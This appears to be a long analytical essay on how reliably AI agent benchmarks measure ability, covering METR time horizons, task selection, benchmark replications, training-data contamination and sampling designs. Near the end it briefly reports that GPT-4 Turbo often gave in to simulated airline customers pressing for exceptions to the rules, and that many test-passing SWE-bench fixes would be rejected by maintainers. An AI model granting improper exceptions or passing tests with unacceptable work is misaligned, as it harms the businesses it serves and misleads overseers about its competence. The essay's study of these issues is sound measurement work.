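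These intervals are too wide for a question about the listed tasks. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new systems. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in the old software and 270 in the new, with intervals of roughly 100 to 1,300 minutes each time. METR pointed out that such intervals overstate the variation between runs, so it compared the systems task by task instead. It found that two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, had scored significantly higher in the old software.

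### A few tasks can move the horizon by hours

In 2026 METR examined how much its time horizons depend on the choice of tasks and on the analysis. In its March note, it ranks the distribution of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

Repeated runs have limited value here for the same reason as in the 100-task suite. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of these tasks, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If its success probability on the mixed tasks is about one half, two thirds of the variance in its results comes from differences between tasks, so METR would gain more from new tasks than from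 extra runs.

The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Leaving them out changed most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. METR traced Opus 4.6's drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

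This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorization. The RE-Bench tasks involve improving the performance of some system, which Opus 4.6 seems to be good at in general. METR suspects that the fall shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the model's interval as 5 to 66 hours, and both horizons are well inside it.

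Choices in the analysis matter less, though they can have odd effects. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

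The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are probably rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any figure from zero to 60%. The published interval does not account for the choice of curve or the noise in the times, but most of the alternatives METR tried gave horizons inside it.

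### What happened when METR changed the suite

Version 1.1, released in January 2026, shows how the estimates change when some of the tasks change. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, for four of the models that METR measured on both versions.

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
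|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's release lists old and new horizon estimates for seven models, and the new estimate is inside the old interval for all of them except the GPT-4 model. The overlap between the two suites makes this test easier to pass, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks and nearly half of the new suite is unchanged from the old one.

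METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it has no rigid criteria for selecting them. It accepts this "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in order to have a better suite. The population behind a time horizon is therefore whatever tasks METR's current methods of finding, checking and repairing them would produce, and it changes when those methods change.

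### The dispute over the population

A main author of the original paper went further in a January 2026 note for METR, writing that the distribution the tasks come from is not very well defined. This may matter little for short software tasks, but it matters more when people extrapolate to horizons of months or years. Every task in the suite is self-contained, while most months-long human projects require people to work together. The author therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

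The same note says that METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage within one or two years. This selects tasks by difficulty, although METR tries to design them to be equally fair to people and models. The note acknowledges that selection bias remains possible.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, where an agent has to read a screen and click, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. An interval that covers a factor of two in each direction doesn't account for a difference of that size, because the task families it resamples contain mainly software work.

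Critics argue that the suite is a poor guide even to software work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and says the human times came from a small, biased group of people. He draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the suite favors clear-cut tasks because they must be scored automatically.

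Kwa and colleagues had already tested some of these objections. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement. But even the messiest tasks in the suite are scored automatically, so the comparison doesn't cover work that no program can score.

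METR also tested agents on a small set of code changes from its own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. This partly answers Witkin's complaint about the human sample, because the horizon is explicitly based on people who don't know the project. If a job would take a company's own staff two hours, an agent with a two-hour horizon is likely to do worse on it than the horizon suggests.

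Naam's main evidence is data from AI companies about their own research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, agents working on their own in October completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably under four hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a model released eight months earlier.

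The two figures differ in more than their tasks. METR scores success automatically, while OpenAI estimates it on real work. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the code, the gap METR found between maintainers and contractors could explain much of the difference between the figures. The average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, so a different mix of these jobs would give a different horizon, even within one company.

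The growth in OpenAI's figures is closer to METR's account. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, but it doesn't establish the faster pace METR has measured since 2024. At an 80% success rate, however, Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

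### Why the trend is firmer than the levels

METR's main defence is that its critics, and many of its admirers, pay too much attention to individual models' horizons. In the January note, the writer has "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stands by the long-run trend. Models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in the original paper, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon.

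Suppose an unlucky choice of tasks multiplies all horizons by the same factor c. Going from an old model with horizon h₁ to a new one with horizon h₂, the number of doublings is

log₂(ch₂/ch₁) = log₂(h₂/h₁),

so c cancels out. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons double every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. That is an uncertainty of about 19% in each direction, while a single horizon could be wrong by a factor of two. Comparisons between two models benefit in the same way, as paired comparisons of scores do.

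The cancellation fails if the tasks favour some models over others. In the change to version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 16-fold (4.0 doublings) on the original suite and 59-fold (5.9 doublings) on the new one. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days for the models measured on each suite. Leaving out the public tasks also shortened Opus 4.6's horizon far more than those of most other models, which reduced its lead. METR's author therefore sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

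Trends from different suites can differ even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect that part of the cause is the human times for SWE-bench, which are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. These estimates seem to understate how long a contractor needs for the easiest bugs, which would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and the growth look too fast.

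*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, supports METR's distinction between trends and levels. It varied the human times to reflect their uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times, however, could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would affect the trend, but the analysis could not test this.

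Even if the doubling time were reliable, some doublings would take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Among tasks that take a human between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

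METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the tasks are far longer than the original ones and others are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. As with the revision of FrontierMath, a difference between an old horizon and a new one can come from the tasks as well as the models.

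## What happens when agents are given fresh tasks

If a suite's tasks are like random draws from a population, a second suite built by the same process should give the same agent almost the same score. The two scores would differ only by chance, and the population formula gives the likely size of the difference.

Suppose the evaluator from the 100-task example builds a second, independent suite of 100 tasks and again runs the agent five times on each. Each score has a variance of 0.0021, as before, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 0.0042 and a standard error of 6.5 points. If both suites are random samples from one population, the scores will differ by more than about 13 points (1.96 × 6.5) only 5% of the time, so a larger gap is evidence against that assumption.

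A smaller gap only weakly supports the claim. If the new tasks were 10 points harder on average, the observed gap would exceed 13 points only about a third of the time. Running more agents helps only to a limited extent, because agents tend to fail the same tasks and an unlucky batch of tasks lowers all their scores together. Judging the gap by the variation between reruns would also be a mistake, because the fixed-suite formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference, which would make an ordinary gap of 5 points look decisive.

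A gap between old and new scores can have four explanations:

- Chance made one of the suites unusually easy or hard.
- The population changed, for instance because the new tasks come from other projects or a later year.
- The original makers selected their tasks in a way that the new makers did not reproduce, such as by discarding unclear bug reports.
- Developers trained the agent on the old tasks or tuned it to do well on them.

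An agent may score lower on fresh tasks because they are of a different kind from the old ones, or because it was trained on the old ones. If the tasks are of a different kind, the old score may still hold for other tasks of the old kind, but if the agent was trained on the old tasks, it may do worse on any task it has not seen. The drop in one agent's score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a study needs further comparisons.

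### Two rebuilt tests

The best-known replication is in image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare models for almost a decade. They collected new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling process as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they paid online workers to pick out the photos that showed a given object. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

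Image classifiers lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11 to 14 points on new ImageNet pictures, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 pictures, chance would move a score by only about one point, so it cannot explain the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues conclude that years of tuning to the old pictures are an unlikely explanation for the lower scores on the new ones. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had developed them after the longest period of tuning. But they lost less than the older models. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues cannot exclude a form of tuning that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

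Selection had a large effect. For each ImageNet candidate, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it, and then built three test sets from the same pool of photos:

| Photos chosen for each class | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any photo picked by at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
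| The ten photos picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photos from one source, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks tested.

Even the matched set was imperfectly matched, because the recorded shares came from about ten workers per photo and were noisy. If nine out of ten workers picked a photo, some of those votes may have been luck, which is more likely when the photo comes from a pool with many poor ones. Matching on noisy shares can therefore yield harder photos than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the shares again and corrected for the bias in the matching. Only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

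Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) found further evidence of training on old tasks when they replicated a mathematics test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, they had people write 1,205 new word problems, called GSM1k, to match the widely used GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems as examples, worked without language models, and aimed for the same numbers of solution steps. The researchers then dropped some problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched.

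Several checks tested how closely the new problems matched those in GSM8K. When people had to find the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute contest, other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

The models whose scores dropped most did 8 points worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Chance is an unlikely cause, because that drop is about five standard errors for sets of this size. Harder problems probably don't explain it either, because some models with similar GSM8K scores did not drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K problems, with a rank correlation of 0.6. For the models that dropped most, training on the GSM8K problems is the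 most likely cause of much of the gap.

Even the models that did worse on the new problems had not simply memorized the answers. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that these models could solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, since the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a gap between the two scores. A model without a gap may therefore still have trained on the old problems.

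### Problems with publication dates

Publication dates let an evaluator compare old and new tasks within one source. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared. A model cannot have trained on the solution to a problem that appeared after its training data ended. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those published from November 2023, its official cutoff date. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable.

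If LeetCode had published harder problems, every model's score should have fallen at about the same date. An evaluator can account for changes in difficulty by comparing the agent with a control model whose training data extend past all the problems. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 60% on problems published before its training cutoff to 45% on later ones, while the control's falls from 65% to 60% on the same two sets. The agent's extra fall is 15 − 5 = 10 points. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes in difficulty if they affect both models equally.

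*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies this method to LiveCodeBench. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the extra fall was 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. As a check, the study repeated the calculation with false cutoff dates. The clearest effects appeared at false dates in April and May 2024, not at the model's approximate true cutoff in July. This could be because the training data contained solutions to problems from that spring, but the study cannot rule out chance and does not claim to have detected training on the test problems.

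In an earlier study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on contest problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems came out before the models' training cutoff in September 2021. A general rise in difficulty would not explain why copies on GitHub stopped making a difference for later problems. One of the study's two sources of problems had only 73 from after the cutoff, so the evidence there is thin.

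A score that doesn't fall after a model's training cutoff doesn't rule out a gap between older and newer tasks, because rewording the tasks can hide it. *Test of Time* (2025) used o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing what a correct program had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the later problems in their original wording, but they showed no clear drop on the reworded versions.

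### Fresh bugs for coding agents

Suites of fresh tasks also exist for agents that repair software. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic process that turns recently fixed bugs on GitHub into tasks. They ran each model five times in the same simple harness.

Badertdinov and colleagues ran a direct version of the replication test by comparing scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April, all made by the same process. Judging by the published percentages, the two batches had 117 and 105 tasks. Of the 13 model configurations, GPT-4.1 changed the most, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. They call this a noticeable decline, but the difference has a standard error of up to 6 points, so it is well within what chance could produce, as are the other 12 changes.

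The same models did better on the older SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% |

The gap for DeepSeek-V3-0324 is 18 points, which is about four standard errors, or three and a half after allowing for some bugs coming from the same repository. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, though it could explain the whole gap for the four weakest models.

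The study can't separate the other three explanations. The fresh tasks come from many more repositories. People screened the old tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, while software selected the new ones. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new tasks may be impossible to solve from the description. Every model compared came out after SWE-bench was public, so any of them could have been trained on it, and none can serve as a control.

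*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with 1,319 newer bugs from 93 repositories. With identical settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.3% of the new tasks. It solved 23.0% of the 216 new tasks that came from eight repositories also in SWE-bench, and 18.9% of the rest.

Zhang, He and colleagues take this 4-point difference as a sign that agents are overfitted to the old repositories, but its standard error is at least 3 points, so it could easily be chance. Even on new bugs from the eight old repositories, the agent scored 20 points lower than on the old suite, so new repositories alone do not explain the gap. The mix of repositories still changed. According to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), 850 of the 2,294 bugs in the original SWE-bench came from Django, and none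 of the new bugs do.

Many of the new bugs were already public when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but the agent did about as well on the latest ones as on those from early 2024. Having a fix on GitHub before the model's release was evidently not enough for a high score, which makes a simple explanation based on training data less likely. If training explains the result on SWE-bench Verified, the model may have seen many copies of those tasks, or developers may have tuned their agents on that suite.

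Task selection could also explain the gap. The agent solved 48% of the new bugs whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, and under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files or over 100 lines. In a simplified case where every fix is either small or large, and the agent solves 48% of bugs with small fixes and 10% of those with large ones, it would score 43% on a suite with 87% small fixes and 19% on a suite with 24% small fixes. This would reproduce the whole gap without any training on the old tasks. Testing this explanation would require comparing success rates on old and new bugs with fixes of the same size.

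Direct evidence shows that models have seen the old tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite one study in which leading models reproduced official SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere, and an OpenAI test in which every leading model could reproduce fixes or details of some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These findings don't show how many points the exposure adds. *BenchChecker* (2026) tries to estimate this by identifying bugs in existing suites that a model probably did not see in training. Models from companies that keep their weights private did significantly worse on those bugs. Because all the bugs come from the original suites, a change of source cannot explain the result. But the unseen bugs may be harder, and nobody outside the companies can check what was in the training data. METR had a similar difficulty when leaving out public tasks shortened one model's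 time horizon.

### How much one month can differ from the next

By 2026, coding agents scored much higher on both old and fresh tasks. In February, the SWE-bench team ran current models in one simple harness, and gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists the results. AI-Radar (2026) and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026) give scores for the 48 fresh SWE-rebench tasks from January. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard gives scores for the 57 tasks from February.

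| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks, January 2026 | Fresh tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 37.9% | 58.5% |

On average, the four models scored 28 points lower on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but only 11 points lower on the February tasks. Estimates of how much SWE-bench Verified overstates an agent's ability could therefore differ greatly depending on the month used. The harnesses and some model settings also differed between SWE-bench Verified and the fresh tasks, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the tasks.

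The models scored an average of 17 points higher in February than in January, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce with such small batches of tasks. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but this covers only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. The model solved 34 of the February tasks in all five runs and 17 in none, which implies a standard error of about 6 points for new tasks from the same source.

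SWE-rebench also changed its methods that month. It dropped an 80-step limit, removed worked examples from the agent's instructions, and, for some tasks, added the names of functions that the tests would call. The last change probably made those tasks easier. Any of these changes, or an easier batch of bugs, could have raised the scores. Training on the tasks is a less likely cause for models released before the bugs appeared.

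Scores on larger batches vary less by chance. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026), the next update combined tasks from March, April and part of May into a batch of 110. A score on 110 tasks has a standard error of at most 4.8 points, compared with at most 6.6 for 57 tasks.

By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That score leaves almost no room to measure further progress on the old suite, but a buyer can't infer from it how many fresh bugs the model would fix.

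### Stable rankings and falling scores

Defenders of old benchmarks often point out that models rank nearly the same on new tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews further cases from image recognition in which scores fell a lot but rankings held. Stable rankings support using the old suite to choose between models, but not using its score to predict how often a model will succeed.

In the 2025 comparison of old and fresh bugs, the models ranked almost the same on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and the models in each pair scored within about a point of each other on the fresh bugs. But a firm that used DeepSeek-V3-0324's 40% score on SWE-bench Verified to predict its performance on the fresh bugs would have expected nearly twice as many fixes as the model made.

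Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Each model has a skill s, and the tasks' difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The model's accuracy is

Φ[(s − m)/√(v + 1)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Take two models with skills of 1 and 2, and let v be 1. On tasks with an average difficulty of 0, they score 76% and 92%. If the average difficulty rises to 1, they score 50% and 76%. The ranking is unchanged, although the weaker model has lost 26 points and the stronger one 16.

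A perfect rank correlation would therefore give no information about m, the difficulty of the tasks. The same example shows why a smaller drop in a strong model's score does not prove that its developers avoided training on the old tasks. Better models' scores may fall less when tasks get harder, so Zhang, Da and colleagues compared models with similar scores on the old problems.

Fresh tasks can change how models rank if they affect some models' scores more than others'. In GSM1k, the scores of models that had apparently trained on the old problems fell relative to those of models that had not. Adding new tasks that favour different skills could also change the rankings, even if no model had seen the old tasks.

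### What two matching suites have in common

The two SWE-rebench batches from 2025 gave similar results, which suggests that the process produces tasks of fairly stable difficulty. But both batches contain only tasks that passed the same filters, which reduced about 450,000 proposed code changes to 21,336 tasks, or 5%. Each task had to come from a Python project with a permissive licence, include tests written along with the fix, and change between one and 15 files. A language model also had to work out how to install the software, and it succeeded for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. If a company's software is difficult to install, there may be no tasks like its own in any batch.

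Andriushchenko (2026) describes the current collection of 860 tasks as filtered for quality, difficulty and reproducibility. If curators apply the same filters every month, agents can score similarly on each month's tasks even if those tasks differ from the work that agents do for users.

Matching suites can also share mistakes in scoring. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that maintainers would not accept half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 50% of tasks in each of two suites, and maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions in both. The suites' scores match, but the agent would deliver acceptable fixes for only 25% of the bugs.

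Faulty scoring can also make agents look worse. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of agents' runs on the airline part of τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks an agent solved in all five runs, averaged over 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. A second suite with the same proportion of errors would probably have reproduced the lower figure. Newer suites can have faulty tasks too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a review of all 731 public tasks in a benchmark designed to succeed SWE-bench Verified. After the review, the benchmark's makers repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

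Finally, two suites can give similar results because both leave out the same feature of real work. On the sound τ-bench tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo solved roughly equal shares in all five runs. On 13 tasks in which a simulated customer pressed for an exception to the airline's rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real customers may push more often than simulated ones. If two suites from the same makers both contain few such customers, both could give the models similar scores, even though an airline that used GPT-4 Turbo would pay out far more improper refunds than one that used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

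## Designs and corrections that support a population claim

To estimate how well an agent would do on a particular body of work, an evaluator can test it on tasks drawn at random from that work. If only an existing suite is available, the evaluator can sometimes correct the agent's score for known differences between the suite and the work, or at least calculate how far off the score could be.

### Drawing tasks from a workload

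Suppose that 3,200 of the 8,000 tickets in the software company's log ask for bug fixes and 4,800 ask for new features. The evaluator first has to define the workload, which includes choosing a unit, such as tickets or hours of work. If the agent does worse on long tickets, its success rate per ticket will be higher than its success rate per hour of work. The evaluator then uses the log as the sampling frame, divides it into strata (groups of similar tickets, such as bug fixes and features), and draws tickets at random within each stratum.

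If the agent solves 70% of the bug fixes and 30% of the features, its accuracy on the whole log is 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 30% = 46%. With one run per ticket, a plain random sample of 100 tickets has a standard error of 5.0 points. Drawing exactly 40 bug fixes and 60 features lowers it to 4.6 points. Strata are more useful when one kind of work is rare, because the evaluator can draw extra tickets of that kind and measure it separately. The overall average must then weight each stratum by its share of the log.

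*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests agents on a stratified random sample of 115 tasks from a list of 750. The sample has 35 of the 300 tasks about Wikipedia, 50 of the 300 about running an online shop and 30 of the 150 about moderating Reddit, so the inclusion probabilities are 11.7%, 16.7% and 20%. Wikipedia tasks make up 40% of the list but only 30% of the sample, so a plain average would give them too little weight. Horvitz–Thompson weighting can correct this because the inclusion probabilities are known.

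Evaluators can disclose all this briefly. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), which compares programs that choose a language model for each request, has one table that gives the eligible population, number of tasks, selection method, random seed and exclusions for each benchmark. The 60 prompts from RouterBench are a random sample of 36,497, while the 100 tasks from WebArena are the first 100 of 367 listed, so of these two samples only the RouterBench one has a design-based standard error.

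### A random sample of scientists' requests

For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real use of an agent that their employer, K-Dense, offers to scientists through a web service. They drew 200 of about 18,000 logged sessions with equal probability and used the user's first message from each, word for word, with any attached files. They ran nine models once on each request and had three AI judges grade the models' answers and output files.

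Some models refused some requests for safety reasons. To compare all nine models on the same tasks, Brueckner and colleagues kept only the 178 of 200 sessions that ran to completion under every model. They report the 22 exclusions and point out that the benchmark therefore gives no information about requests close to a company's safety limits.

The 178 requests are a random sample of the opening requests on this service that all nine models would attempt. Brueckner and colleagues left out the service's many follow-up messages, and they warn that its traffic "is not a random sample of science". They ran the models in a standard harness without the databases and scientific tools that K-Dense's customers get, so the scores do not measure how well the commercial service works.

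The paper computes 95% intervals by resampling sessions, and states that these don't cover variation between runs. That caveat is too cautious for a claim about the population of requests, because resampling tasks that were each run once also captures variation between runs. But one run per task is not enough to compute an interval for these 178 tasks alone.

Because the makers did not require checkable answers, the sample includes requests that most suites would exclude. This makes the scoring more uncertain. The strictest judge considered 22.2% of all runs fully successful, and the most lenient 48.9%. Drawing more sessions would not reduce that gap. The requests also contain users' private files, so K-Dense doesn't release them, and outsiders cannot test a new model on the same tasks.

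### Losing the random sample

Several other suites begin with a random sample of real sessions but then select from it in a way that leaves the inclusion probabilities unknown. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) sampled 20,000 coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026, taking about the same number each day. Sessions on busy days therefore had a lower chance of selection, which daily traffic counts could correct. Of the 20,000 sessions, 14,603 involved code. An algorithm picked 300 of these to match the overall mix of requests, and a second step reduced the 300 to 129, partly by favouring tasks that distinguish well between agents.

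After the last step, the probability that a given session became a task is unknown. The suite may match the traffic's mix of task types but contain too few requests that every agent can handle. A score from a random sample of 129 of the 14,603 sessions would have had a standard error of at most 4.4 points, although some of those sessions would probably have been impossible to turn into tasks.

In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) took requests from sessions between Meta's developers and a coding assistant. They kept only single-message sessions whose results a program could test and whose code changes the company had approved and merged. They also had to be able to undo each change cleanly in the current code. Requiring a merged change excluded requests that developers abandoned after the assistant failed. The five models they tested solved 42.9% to 58.2% of the tasks, and would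 probably have solved a smaller share of all the requests.

Evaluators can keep track of lost sessions by working down a randomly ordered list and recording why each unusable session failed. Replacing an unusable session with the next one on the list, without recording it, would hide the loss. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) lists how many sessions each of its first four rules removed, which together reduced 5,851 coding sessions to 3,805.

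*RealClawBench* publishes similar counts, starting with 76,155 sessions in which an agent used tools and ending with 281 tasks. It drew candidate sessions before filtering for quality, so that the filter could not change the target mix of categories. But the sessions that remain may still be unusual for their category, since only 6,995 of 40,713 cleaned sessions (17%) passed the quality filter.

### Reweighting an existing suite

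Suppose the company already has results from a suite of 80 bug fixes and 20 features. The agent solves 70% of the bug fixes and 30% of the features, so it scores 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%. The company's own work is 40% bug fixes and 60% features. Weighting the two success rates by those shares requires no new runs and gives 46%, which is 16 points lower.

Statisticians call this post-stratification. In general, the estimate is the sum over strata of

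share of the workload × success rate in the suite.

In this example, each bug fix in the suite counts as half a task and each feature as three, so the estimate depends heavily on only 20 features. Its standard error is 6.5 points, compared with 4.6 for a suite of 100 tasks with the right mix, and its 95% interval runs from 33% to 59%. The reweighted suite is only as precise as a suite of 50 tasks with the right mix.

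The company may also have to estimate what share of its own work each task type makes up. If it classifies a random sample of 200 tickets, the estimated share of bug fixes has a standard error of 3.5 points. Since the two success rates differ by 40 points, this adds only 1.4 points of uncertainty to the accuracy estimate. An out-of-date estimate of the mix could cause a larger error. If bug fixes have risen to half of the work, the correct accuracy is 50%.

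Evaluators can easily check how much reweighting could change a score before doing it. The total variation distance between two mixes is the share of tasks that would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. Reweighting can change a score by at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest category success rates. For the company, this limit is 0.40 × 40 = 16 points, which equals the drop from 62% to 46%.

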